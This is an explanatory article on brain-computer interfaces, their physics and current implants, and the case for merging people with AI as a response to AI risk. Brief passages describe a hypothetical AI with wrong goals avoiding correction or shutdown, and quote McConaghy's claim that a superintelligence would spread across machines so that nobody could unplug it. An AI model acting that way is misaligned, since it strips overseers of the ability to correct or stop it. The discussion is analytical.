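# Brain-computer interfaces and merging with AI as a response to AI risk

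## What is a brain-computer interface, and what would merging with AI mean?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands or messages, stimulates the brain to deliver information, or does both. Researchers have developed BCIs mostly for medicine, to restore movement or communication after a stroke, a spinal injury or a disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. A few technologists, including Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, argue for a larger use: merging people with artificial intelligence so that it does not overtake them. Whether that makes sense depends on what the devices can physically do and on what "merging" means, since the word can refer to several quite different arrangements.

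The term BCI dates from 1973, and its meaning has widened since. *Brain Computer Interfaces, a Review* (Nicolas-Alonso and Gomez-Gil, 2012) describes a system that lets brain activity alone control a computer or other device. *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer definition, under which a BCI may also "modify brain activity using targeted delivery of stimuli". Recording and interpreting brain activity is called reading, and changing it by stimulation to convey information to the person is called writing.

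### How neurons signal

The human brain has roughly 80 billion neurons, according to Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*. A neuron that receives enough input fires a spike, a pulse of 70 to 110 millivolts across its membrane that lasts less than two milliseconds. The spike runs along the cell's output fibre to junctions called synapses, where it triggers a slower, smaller voltage change in the next neuron. This change is 0.1 to 10 millivolts and lasts 10 to 20 milliseconds, according to *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis*. Firing rates range from less than one spike every ten seconds in some neurons to 500 a second in others.

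Each of these events drives a small current through the fluid around the cell, and together the currents produce a voltage at every point in the brain. Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch (2012) explain in *The origin of extracellular fields and currents* that synapses usually contribute most to this voltage. Spikes are so short that those of neighbouring cells rarely coincide, whereas the slower synaptic currents of many cells overlap. The large pyramidal cells of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) also stand parallel to one another, so their fields reinforce each other.

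A neuron takes in current at one place and releases it at another. The voltages from these opposite currents partly cancel, so the total falls with the square of the distance, faster than the voltage from a single point of current, which is inversely proportional to distance. An electrode twice as far away therefore picks up a quarter of the signal, mixed with the signals of many more cells. To record one neuron's spikes, an electrode must be within a fraction of a millimetre of it.

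### From electrode to cursor

Suppose a person with paralysis has an array of electrodes in the motor cortex, the region that plans and commands movement, and tries to move a hand to the right. The system samples the voltage at each electrode at least 10,000 times a second. The raw signal combines slow voltage changes, summed over many cells, with spikes, the brief electrical pulses of nearby neurons. A high-pass filter removes the slow changes and leaves the spikes. Software then counts how many times the voltage crosses a set threshold in each short window of time.

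The stream of signals from one electrode is called a channel. The Utah array, a small grid of silicon needles used in many of the landmark studies, has up to 96 electrodes, and Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024, according to *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026).

The counts go to a decoder, the trained program that turns recorded signals into movements, words or other output. The simplest decoders are weighted sums. If r₁ to r₉₆ are the rates on 96 channels, each measured against its own resting level, the cursor's sideways speed is

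v = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₉₆r₉₆

and training means finding the weights. Researchers ask the person to attempt known movements and fit the weights that best reproduce them. A channel that speeds up when the person tries to go right gets a positive weight, and one that slows down gets a negative weight. The cursor moves, the person sees where it went and corrects, and so the loop closes. Over weeks both sides of the loop shift: people change their neural strategy in response to the decoder, and scar tissue or slight movement of the electrodes alters which cells each channel records. Counting all the crossings on a channel, without trying to assign each to a particular neuron, seems to hold up better as cells come and go.

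The same chain works with much poorer signals. Jain and colleagues describe a 1991 system in which people moved a cursor up and down using electrodes on the scalp. When someone moves a limb, or just imagines moving it, an 8–12 Hz rhythm weakens over the motor cortex on the opposite side of the brain. To move the cursor, the decoder only had to track the strength of that rhythm.

### What the skull and the blood take away

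Electroencephalography (EEG), the scalp method, is cheap, portable and safe, but its sensors have to record through the skull, which conducts electricity badly. The skull weakens the current and spreads it sideways, so patterns that were distinct at the brain's surface are blurred together at the scalp. Buzsáki and colleagues estimate that a single scalp electrode integrates activity over 10 square centimetres or more, and that the result has little discernible relationship to the firing of individual neurons. Adding electrodes and modelling the head's anatomy can recover some of the detail but not all of it, because many different arrangements of current inside the head produce the same pattern outside.

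Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the same currents, and these fields pass through bone with much less distortion. But the equipment is bulky, because conventional MEG sensors work only near absolute zero and inside a shielded room.

Other methods measure changes in blood flow instead of electrical activity. Active neurons release chemicals that widen nearby vessels, and the fresh blood brings more oxygen than the cells consume. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects this change because haemoglobin's magnetic properties depend on whether it is carrying oxygen. According to *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026), blood volume usually starts to rise half a second to two seconds after a stimulus, peaks at about four to six seconds and settles within fifteen. The delay comes from the blood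 vessels, so a faster scanner would not shorten it.

Near-infrared sensing shines light through the scalp and infers blood oxygen from the light that scatters back, so it has the same lag and reaches only the outer part of the brain. Functional ultrasound detects blood moving in very small vessels and is far sharper, but bone is again an obstacle. *Controlled noninvasive modulation of deep brain regions in humans* reports that the skull weakens ultrasound by a factor of 4.5 to 64, depending on the person and the part of the skull. In *Mobile human brain imaging using functional ultrasound*, Soloukey, Verhoef and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by imaging two men who already had plastic in place of part of the skull, after surgery for other reasons. They took four images a second at a resolution of about 0.2 mm, and in one of the men they found consistent signals over 20 months, even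 while he was walking. The demonstration is impressive, but it involved very few people.

Most of the resolution figures below come from Nicolas-Alonso and Gomez-Gil, with the ultrasound figures from Zhang and from Soloukey and colleagues.

| Method | What it measures | Spatial resolution | Temporal resolution | Surgery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Summed electrical fields at the scalp | About 10 mm | 1–50 ms | No |
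| MEG | Magnetic fields of the same currents | About 5 mm | 1–50 ms | No |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen, whole brain | About 1 mm | Seconds; signal peaks 3–6 s after activity | No |
| Near-infrared light | Blood oxygen, outer brain only | 5 mm to centimetres | About 1 s, plus the blood's delay | No |
| Functional ultrasound | Blood volume in small vessels | 0.1–0.2 mm | 1–2 s | In adults, a window in the skull |
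| Electrodes on the brain's surface (electrocorticography, ECoG) | Summed fields at the cortex | About 1 mm | About 3 ms | Yes, through the skull |
| Electrodes in a blood vessel | Summed fields, through the vessel wall | Coarser than other implants | Milliseconds | Yes, but without opening the skull |
| Intracortical electrodes | Spikes and local fields | 0.05 mm for one neuron, 0.5 mm for local fields | About 3 ms or better | Yes, into brain tissue |

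The range for EEG and MEG is wide because Zhang gives one millisecond and Nicolas-Alonso and Gomez-Gil give fifty. By either figure, both methods are much faster than those that rely on changes in the blood.

An fMRI image with a resolution of one millimetre averages over tens of thousands of neurons at every point, since Marblestone and colleagues' figures imply an average of about 67,000 neurons in each cubic millimetre of human brain. Electrodes on the brain's surface also record many neurons together, around 500,000 according to Jain and colleagues. Only intracortical implants reach individual neurons in people, and a thousand electrodes sample a tiny fraction of the brain's 80 billion neurons, all from one small patch.

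In 2013, Marblestone and colleagues examined the physical limits on recording every neuron in a brain, using the mouse as their test case. Capturing the fastest spike trains takes a thousand samples per second from each neuron, which amounts to at least 75 billion bits per second for a mouse and 80 trillion for a human. These figures are for raw signal, and the information a person can deliberately convey is vastly smaller. Heat is also a constraint. Common guidelines for implants allow a temperature rise of 2°C and 40 milliwatts per square centimetre of device surface, and a 96-channel system of the time already came close to the surface limit. Electronics have improved since then, but the tissue's tolerance for heat has not. Electrodes also take up room, and the group assumed they could fill at most 1% of brain volume, a figure they described as a first guess.

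Everything above concerns reading from the brain. Writing to it requires making neurons fire, or stopping them from firing, in a pattern the brain can use. Sensors such as EEG caps and MRI scanners only measure, so they cannot do this. Ultrasound can image the brain and, in another form, stimulate it, but Zhang found no demonstration in animals or people of the two working together as a single interface.

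### Why AI enters the picture

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. This is difficult because engineers build these systems by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the system scores well in training, rather than by writing rules for the desired behaviour, and a system can score well for reasons nobody intended. People notice and correct this while the system is weak. The fear of losing control concerns systems that plan and act better than their supervisors, who may then be unable to check the work. A system pursuing the wrong goal would also get further by avoiding correction or shutdown. People could also lose control without any system having a bad goal, if competing firms and governments hand over one decision after another because waiting for human judgment slows them down too much.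 Researchers disagree sharply about how likely any of this is.

In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long described three ways BCIs might help with AI risk, a division he took from an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg. BCIs could enhance people, by adding new senses or improving thought, so that humans are better matched against capable machines. They could let people merge with AI. Or they could help align AI that remains separate, by supplying richer data about what people think and value than their words and clicks provide. Long supposed that helping with alignment would require only reading from the brain, perhaps with existing sensors, while enhancement and merging would also require writing to it. He expected significant enhancement or merging to require breakthroughs in materials and implantation, and he left the details of merging for later work.

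### Four things called merging

Strictly speaking, merging means joining a person and an AI so closely that they act as one agent. People also use the word for looser arrangements, four of which are worth distinguishing. A woman who has to answer a difficult letter from her landlord can illustrate the differences.

With a faster command channel, she tells an AI what to write by thinking the instruction instead of typing it. The AI writes a draft, and she reads it on a screen and decides whether to send it. The implant only has to read signals from her brain, so this is the closest of the four arrangements to what implants already do when they let people with paralysis move a cursor. A successful cursor trial is therefore evidence for this arrangement but not for the other three. The AI is as separate from her as before, with whatever goals its training produced, but she can direct it and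 stop it more quickly.

When the AI is a mental tool, she uses it while thinking, much as she might do a sum in her head. If she wonders what the law says about deposits, for example, she gets an answer. To deliver that answer through the brain, the device has to write as well as read, but if an earpiece will do, she needs no implant to receive it. She still chooses what to ask and whether to believe the reply. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the unpublished draft, has argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* on brain implants that there is no philosophical reason to treat such technology as fundamentally different from older aids. A piano lesson, a drug or an implant might make learning the piano easier, but none of them makes anyone a pianist at once. The comparison fits a mental tool well, because its user still does the judging.

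It fits less well once the AI becomes a layer that feels like part of the self. She then never asks the AI for a reply. A good one simply occurs to her, and she cannot tell whether her neurons or the machine produced it. The interface would have to write something as rich as an intuition into her brain without it seeming to come from outside. But a thought can feel like one's own without being under one's control. People check a suggestion on a screen more readily than an idea they believe they had themselves, so making the AI feel like part of her also removes the point at which she would have caught its mistake.

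Gradual replacement goes further, with artificial components taking over functions of her brain one after another until they do most of the thinking that goes into the letter. This would take more than recording neurons, because engineers would have to know what each piece of tissue computes and build something that does the same job while connected to everything around it. No existing BCI comes close to that. She could switch off a command channel and go back to typing, but if she switched off the replacement parts she would lose the abilities they had taken over, much as she might in a stroke.

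## Where does the argument for merging come from, and how does it run?

People proposed joining minds to computers decades before anyone offered it as protection against AI. The early advocates wanted faster research, easier space travel or more intelligence. Elon Musk and Sam Altman turned the idea into a response to AI risk in 2016 and 2017. Both use the word "merge", but their arguments differ.

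### Before AI risk

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took the title of *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) from biology. His example was the fig tree, which relies on one species of insect to pollinate it. The insect's larvae live and feed inside the fig, so neither can manage without the other. Licklider wanted people and computers to work together that closely. People would set goals, suggest hypotheses and judge results, while computers would search, calculate and plot. He contrasted this with tools that merely extend a person's arm or eye, and with automated systems that use people only for the jobs engineers have failed to automate.

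In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider tracked what he did during the hours he counted as work. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case he had to compare six experiments that had all measured the same quantity differently. Converting the data took several hours, and seeing the answer then took a few seconds. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. Still, he was held back by the clerical work around his thinking rather than by the speed at which he could get thoughts out of his head.

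Licklider called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", and he thought input and output equipment was the least advanced part of computing, since most machines offered nothing better than an electric typewriter. He proposed a desk surface on which both person and computer could draw, large wall displays and speech recognition, none of which involved the brain directly.

Licklider also expected the partnership to end. He was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". People would set the goals "at least in the early years". He described a productive interval before machines took the lead, and did not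 claim that the partnership would stop them from taking it.

Also in 1960, Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg" in an article about space travel. They proposed drugs and implanted devices that would regulate an astronaut's body automatically, leaving the astronaut free to explore and think. Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report on augmenting human intellect treated a person and their language, tools, methods and training as one system that designers could improve as a whole. In 1973 Jacques Vidal, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, made the first proposal for a BCI. He asked whether the electrical signals that EEG picks up could carry messages to a computer or control a machine.

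The philosopher Andy Clark argued in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) that people have always been cyborgs, because they readily make tools such as notebooks and phones part of how they think. On his view, reliable and effortless use can be enough to merge with a technology, even without an implant.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and Google researcher, predicted in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that AI would reach human level by 2029 and that brains would merge with it around 2045. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'* reports that he has kept both dates. His date for the technology that would enable the merger seems less firm. *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007) described him as expecting brain-enhancing robots in the bloodstream "in a couple of decades", or about now, but Kurzweil's 2024 sequel puts them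 in the 2030s.

Under the newer plan, microscopic robots would enter the brain through its smallest blood vessels and connect the top layers of the neocortex, the part of the cortex most involved in reasoning and language, to simulated neurons in the cloud. Simulating a whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second, according to an extract from the sequel published by Znews as *Điều gì xảy ra khi bộ não con người được mở rộng*. Kurzweil estimates that an interface would need only millions to tens of millions of simultaneous connections, because it could ignore most of the brain's activity, including functions such as digestion. Neuralink's N1 has 1,024 channels, about a thousandth of even the lower figure.

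Kurzweil presents merging with AI as growth. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, he believes AI will become part of people instead of replacing them. If so, there would be no separate AI for them to lose control of.

### Musk's third layer

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016. At a technology conference that June, he warned that people might become like house cats to far more intelligent machines, and he suggested adding a digital layer to the brain. The fullest version of the argument for merging is Tim Urban's April 2017 essay on his blog Wait But Why, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, which he wrote after extensive interviews with Musk.

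By then Musk had given up on stopping AI. In 2015 he had told Urban that "we shouldn't build it", but two years later he said that sounding the alarm had achieved nothing and that he would have to help develop AI well. He feared that a small group could monopolise the technology or that an AI could escape control. OpenAI, which he had co-founded with Altman, was meant to reduce the first danger by spreading AI widely, and Neuralink was meant to deal with the second.

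Musk divides the brain into the limbic system, which handles emotions and urges, and the cortex, which reasons and plans. A digital "tertiary layer" would be the third part. Futurism's *Here’s Everything You Need to Know about Elon Musk’s Human/AI Brain Merge* quotes him saying that, in a sense, people already have one in their phones and computers. But he thinks they are badly connected to it, because typing with two thumbs is very slow, and he expects an AI to go its own way if people are "too slow to talk to".

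He then argues that faster communication brings closer integration, and that the more separate an AI is, "the more likely it is to turn on us", because its goals may conflict with human interests. With a fast enough link, the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. Urban uses hunger as an example. People say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and someone whose AI had solved a problem would likewise say "I got it".

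The comparison makes it easier to see how an AI might feel like part of a person. It gives much less reason to think the AI would want what the person wants, since people often have urges that feel entirely their own but work against their plans. Urban wrote that one evening he suddenly understood how the AI could be him, but lost the thought the next day when he tried to explain it to a friend.

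Urban and the technologist Ramez Naam also worked out what access to online knowledge might be like at four levels:

1. The person asks for a fact, and the answer appears as text in the mind's eye.
2. The person asks, and a second later simply knows, as if remembering.
3. The fact is there as soon as the person wants it, and the person cannot tell whether it came from the brain or the cloud.
4. The person gains deep understanding, as if they had read the whole of *Moby Dick* and formed opinions about it.

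Naam thought the last of these would take a very long time, if it ever came. Musk's tertiary layer would have to work at least as smoothly as the third level.

Musk also argued for spreading the power of AI among many people. He hoped for "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" who would make decisions about the future collectively. If everyone had Superman's powers, he said, nobody could dominate, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a disaster. This argument depends on the technology being available to almost everyone, but not on the AI feeling like part of the self.

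Urban objected that even with a whole-brain interface, people would still think vastly more slowly than computers. Musk agreed, but said that a much faster link would still help and that the approach was "directionally correct", though it would not solve every problem. So he was claiming that it would improve the odds, which is easier to defend than a guarantee.

Musk also had a deadline, since he did not want superintelligent AI to develop too far before merging became possible. Fortune's *Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2017) reported that he hoped to bring a product to market in about four years. He told Urban that people with no disability could use the technology in 8 to 10 years, or 2025 to 2027, depending on regulators and on how well it worked for patients. Naam guessed that it might take 50 years. In September 2026, Neuralink's implants were still helping people with paralysis to control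 computers, and healthy people could not get them.

### Altman's two species

Altman made a different argument in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He argues that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight. He therefore writes that "we should all want one team" whose members care about one another's well-being. Otherwise, humanity may turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

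Altman says a merge could mean electrodes in the brain, or that people could "just become really close friends with a chatbot". He believes the merge has already begun, because phones determine what people do, social media feeds how they feel and search engines what they think. The speed of the link between brain and computer plays no part in his argument.

Those examples are awkward for an advocate of merging, because in each of them the software shapes what the person wants in order to meet whatever goal its makers set it to optimise. Altman describes becoming "extremely addicted to the internet" himself until he made a real effort to resist. He says that people need to work out what a successful merge looks like, but the post offers no test for distinguishing one from the kind he complains about. Alex Hudson (2017), replying on his own blog that December, noted that Altman's hopeful outcome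 also assumes that the machines will want to bring people with them.

### The case in 2026

Altman has since softened his language. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar. In May 2026 he said that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them, which The Nation (2026) contrasts with his 2017 post. He also co-founded Merge Labs, a BCI company that plans to use methods such as ultrasound and avoid implants in brain tissue, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. The company raised $252 million in its first funding round in January 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. OpenAI took part, but how much it invested is not public.

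In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI says that technology becomes more useful whenever people gain "a more direct way to express intent", and that BCIs will let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI". It does not give the risk of losing control of AI as a reason for the investment. OpenAI is making these claims about its own investment, in a company that its chief executive helped to found. The announcement also says that AI will have to interpret users' intentions from "limited and noisy signals". Some of what the system treated as the user's intention would therefore be the AI's guess.

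Musk's latest version of the argument relies more on speed. On 23 September 2026 he told China Central Television that, for an AI that communicates at a trillion bits a second, talking to people is like a person talking to a tree. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), he put the human peak at about 100 bits a second. He claimed that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve alignment between people and machines, but he accepted that today's devices are very far from the interface he imagines.

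Musk also said that the link would be too slow even if AI were friendly and willing to serve people. In 2017 he had argued that a slow link makes an AI more likely to turn on them. The newer claim assumes less, because even a willing AI needs to find out what people want. But his own numbers make it hard to believe that people could keep pace. The ratio of a trillion to 100 is ten billion to one, and an interface a thousand times faster than the human peak would only reduce it to ten million to one. The argument therefore works only if a much lower speed is enough for a person to make a difference, and Musk's figures don't show what that speed is.

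Kurzweil became an adviser to the Californian start-up Subsense in September 2026. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the company wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles, which a cap containing magnetic coils would use to read from neurons or stimulate them. Subsense is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed was a mock-up. At the company event where Subsense announced his role, Kurzweil said that the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain, and that separate devices slow people's access to the power of AI. His argument resembles Musk's complaint about thumbs, but it does not present AI as a threat.

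The most sweeping recent case comes from Trent McConaghy, an engineer and entrepreneur who calls his position "bci/acc", meaning that people should accelerate BCI development. In an undated set of slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he rejects nearly all the alternatives. He argues that letting AI take over is unacceptable because people want a role in the future, and that confining it will fail because a superintelligence would spread itself across many machines, and nobody could then unplug it. He considers slowing down impossible because there are "no actual brakes", and he thinks users will always find a way round safeguards added to a finished system. He does not reject aligning an AI while it grows. His answer to whether people could align something a thousand times smarter than they are is "Start with 1x". But he goes on to develop a different idea,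 "a competitive substrate", which means giving human minds hardware that can match the AI's.

McConaghy rejects each alternative in a line or two, and even a good case against all of them would not show that merging works. His plan starts with consumer gadgets. People would send silent messages using eye movements or a non-invasive interface, and read the replies as subtitles on their glasses. A silicon "co-brain" would come next, with at least a hundred times the brain's storage and computing power, though the narrow link to the brain would limit it at first. He expects consumer demand to push people towards implants, or towards optogenetics, which uses genetic modification to make neurons respond to light. If Western governments refuse to allow this, he thinks smaller countries will go first.

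As the link widened, silicon would do more and more of the thinking, until the biological part dropped out. He writes, "Remember, it's all still you!", borrowing Clark's phrase about natural-born cyborgs and pointing out that a bicycle or a keyboard becomes part of the person using it. But a bicycle does none of its rider's thinking, so the comparison gives little support to the final stage of his plan, in which the machine does all the thinking.

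### Five premises

Taken together, these texts yield an argument with five premises:

1. AI will surpass people at almost all intellectual work.
2. People who add nothing to what AI systems do will lose their influence over events.
3. The slow link between brain and computer is what keeps people from adding something.
4. Devices can widen that link far enough, for enough people, before AI has moved too far ahead.
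5. The joined system will still want what the person wants.

If all five are true, people who merge with AI keep a real say in the future, and those who do not merge probably lose theirs.

Almost every author here accepts that AI will surpass people, as Licklider did in 1960. Musk, Altman and McConaghy add that nobody can prevent it. Their argument for merging needs this claim, because if governments could halt or slow AI, that might be simpler than rebuilding the brain. *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, criticises this habit of treating the future as inevitable.

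People could lose influence even without a hostile AI, because competition alone could push firms and governments to hand their decisions over to AI. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, similarly argues that it is hard to see how people will keep their collective grasp on the world without technologies that fuse "man and machine".

The best argument for a faster link is that a brain holds far more than it can express. Urban calls words compressed approximations of thoughts, and Musk gives the example of a bouquet of flowers, which a person can picture at once but would need many words to describe even roughly. If he is right, a better interface would let people contribute what they already have in mind. If thinking itself is too slow, or if the work around it takes most of the time, as it did for Licklider, a faster link would help much less.

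The hope that devices will arrive in time is in tension with the first premise. The faster AI improves, the greater the need for the devices and the less time engineers would have to build them. The people with the strongest motive for merging, those who expect superhuman AI within a few years, therefore also have the least reason to expect it to be possible.

Not every author needs all five premises:

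| Argument | AI surpasses people | People who add nothing lose influence | The slow link is the obstacle | Devices widen it in time | The joined system keeps the person's goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider, 1960 | Accepted but not needed | No | Partly | Screens and speech are enough | In the early years |
| Kurzweil | Yes | No, the aim is growth | Yes | Yes, in the 2030s | Yes |
| Musk, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
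| Musk, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Easier, if the AI is already willing to serve |
| Altman, 2017 | Yes | Conflict between species instead | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes, with no deadline | The AI must read intentions correctly |
| McConaghy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, even with no biological part left |

Altman's argument does not require implants, because friendship with a chatbot could count as a merge for him. It depends much more on shared goals. Faster communication would not stop two species from competing for the same prize; they would stop only if at least one of them came to want something different. Evidence about electrodes and decoding speeds therefore matters directly to Musk's and McConaghy's arguments but hardly at all to Altman's.

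Every version of the argument that offers merging as protection from AI depends on the joined system keeping human goals, the premise its advocates explain least. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), the pseudonymous blogger niplav looked for a clear account of how merging would make AI safer and found none, though he judged Urban's essay the most thorough attempt. He thought the comparison with the limbic system failed because a superhuman AI might be a more intelligent planner than the cortex, with goals of its own, and the limbic system is not.

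## Which brain implants are in people today, and what has Neuralink achieved?

The case for merging with AI depends on devices that could one day give very large numbers of people a higher-bandwidth connection between their brains and computers. In late 2026, almost everyone with a recording implant has paralysis or has lost the ability to speak, and most received the implant in a clinical trial. Neuralink attracts the most money and attention, but it implanted its first patient twenty years after the first academic group did. Several of its rivals place their electrodes in quite different locations.

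### Six programmes

BrainGate began in John Donoghue's laboratory at Brown University in the early 2000s and uses Utah arrays in the motor cortex. In 2006 his team reported that Matthew Nagle, a man paralysed from the neck down, could move a cursor, open email and play video games using signals from his brain (Precision Neuroscience, 2026). A cable connects the array to a metal pedestal that sticks out through the scalp, and equipment outside the body decodes the signals. Research sessions usually take place in participants' homes with a technician present. One man with ALS now uses his arrays at home for much of the day to talk and run his computer.

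Synchron, a company in Brooklyn, implants its device without opening the skull. The Stentrode is a mesh tube lined with electrodes. Doctors insert it through the jugular vein and guide it to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, which took a median of 20 minutes in the company's US trial, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*. Over the year, none of the six participants had a serious brain or blood vessel problem that doctors linked to the device. But 16 electrodes behind a vessel wall pick up only a coarse signal, enough for simple actions such as pointing and clicking.

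Ten people in the United States and Australia received the first version of Synchron's brain implant. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), which relays reporting by Wired, says that Synchron began testing a second version in the spring, with fewer electrodes and a wireless connection, but has paused recruitment because the device did not work as expected. Synchron blames the cable that carries signals from the implant to its electronics, and says it found no safety problem. It is also cutting jobs and working on a different device that will go "beyond the blood vessels".

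Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film with 1,024 electrodes on the surface of the cortex without piercing it. The company says that almost 100 patients have had the array. That is about three times Neuralink's total, but the two aren't comparable because most of Precision's patients had the array in place only briefly, during brain surgery they needed anyway. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it for up to 30 days of use, and Precision is still preparing its first long-term study.

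Paradromics, a Texas company, makes an implant with 421 fine metal wires that enter the cortex. Its first long-term study in people, Connect-One, aims to restore speech. The company's website lists press reports from September 2026 about a woman who communicates through the implant in real time.

Tsinghua University and the company Neuracle developed China's NEO, which has the fewest channels of the six. Its eight electrodes rest on top of the dura, the tough membrane around the brain. They can detect when someone is trying to close a hand, and the system then inflates a glove that closes it. Chinese regulators approved NEO for sale in March 2026 for some people with spinal injuries in the neck. With this one reliable function, it reached the market before any device with a thousand channels.

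In the United States, a new implant normally goes through an early feasibility study in a few people and then a pivotal trial, a larger test of safety and effectiveness, before the FDA decides whether the company may sell it. On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that it had permission to start a pivotal trial called LINK in people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*).

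| Programme | Position of electrodes | Channels | People so far | Where they use it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate | In the cortex | Up to 96 per array, often several arrays | 14 by 2021, more since | Mostly at home, with researchers | Feasibility research since 2004 |
| Synchron | In a vein beside the cortex | 16, fewer in the new version | 10 with the first version | Home | Recruitment for second-version trial paused |
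| Precision | On the cortex | 1,024 | Almost 100, mostly for a short time | Hospital | Cleared for up to 30 days |
| Paradromics | In the cortex | 421 | A few | Trial sites and home | Early feasibility study |
| NEO | On the dura | 8 | More than 30 | Home and clinic | On sale in China |
| Neuralink | In the cortex | 1,024 | More than 30 | Home | Pivotal trial authorised |

### How implants fail

Pushing an electrode into the cortex tears tiny blood vessels and attracts immune cells. Over weeks, these cells wrap the electrode in scar tissue, which pushes neurons away from it, and some of the nearest neurons die. Since electrodes pick up spikes only at very short range, even a thin scar can stop a channel from recording them. Neuralink's threads are much thinner and more flexible than the silicon needles of a Utah array, so they can move with the brain and should do less damage. Their flexibility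 may also let them slip out more easily.

Cables that pass through the skin give bacteria a way in. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface System* (Rubin and colleagues, 2023) provides the best long-term evidence on safety, covering 14 people for a combined 12,203 days, or about 33 years. They had 68 device-related problems, six of them serious. The most common was irritated skin around the pedestal, the connector that passes through the skin. Nobody developed an infection inside the skull or needed the device removed for safety reasons. This is a good record, but 14 people are too few to reveal rare harms. Wireless implants under the skin don't need a pedestal, but replacing a failed battery or circuit usually requires another operation.

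Durability is therefore also a safety question, as Paradromics' chief medical officer, Stephen Ryu, argues. Paradromics (2026) says that its electrodes have recorded stable signals in two sheep for more than four years without shifting. Six more sheep with the complete system have shown stable signals for nearly two years. These are the company's own results, and tests in sheep don't show whether a person would find a cursor harder to control over time.

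Even with a healthy implant, the decoder may become noticeably less accurate within a few days, and the user has to spend time recalibrating it. For someone who depends on the device to speak, this leaves less time for conversation.

*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) concludes that the evidence doesn't yet allow a fair comparison of implant designs. The groups are small, and some people appear in more than one study. Researchers count exposure differently and don't always follow participants for long enough. Tu also counts losing functions that participants have come to rely on as a harm, which a count of infections and bleeds would miss.

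People can lose the use of an implant when the company that made it runs out of money. Second Sight sold a retinal implant to more than 350 people and then stopped supporting it, which left some of them with failing devices and nobody to repair them. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, came closer to the idea of merging. She had a NeuroVista implant that warned her of coming seizures, and she came to feel that she and the device were one. When the company ran out of funds, she had to have it removed, although she and her husband had tried to buy it. A company's finances would matter even more to someone whose implant did part of their thinking.

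### Neuralink before its first patient

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to help people keep up with AI, but he planned from the start to treat patients first. The company described its design in 2019 in *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels*. It had built arrays with up to 3,072 electrodes on 96 flexible threads, along with a robot that could insert six threads a minute while avoiding blood vessels. The company tested the system in rats, using a cable to carry data out of the animal.

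The version for people, the N1, is smaller. It has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*, and it sits in the skull and works without a cable. It has a third as many channels, but a person could use it at home.

Neuralink's first serious public trouble was over its animal experiments. In February 2022 the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, a US group that campaigns against animal testing, complained to the Department of Agriculture about monkey experiments that Neuralink had run with the University of California, Davis. Neuralink replied that six monkeys had been put down on veterinary advice, four of them because of suspected infections linked to the device. That December Reuters reported that Neuralink was under federal investigation and had killed about 1,500 animals in tests since 2018, including more than 280 sheep,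 pigs and monkeys. Employees told Reuters that pressure from Musk to move faster had led to botched experiments, which the company had to repeat.

The total doesn't prove mistreatment, since researchers often kill animals to examine their tissue. The repeated experiments are harder to defend. In 2023 the Department of Agriculture told Congress that it had found no breaches of animal-welfare rules except a 2019 incident that Neuralink had already reported. But that June, FDA inspectors found poor record-keeping and quality control at one of Neuralink's animal laboratories.

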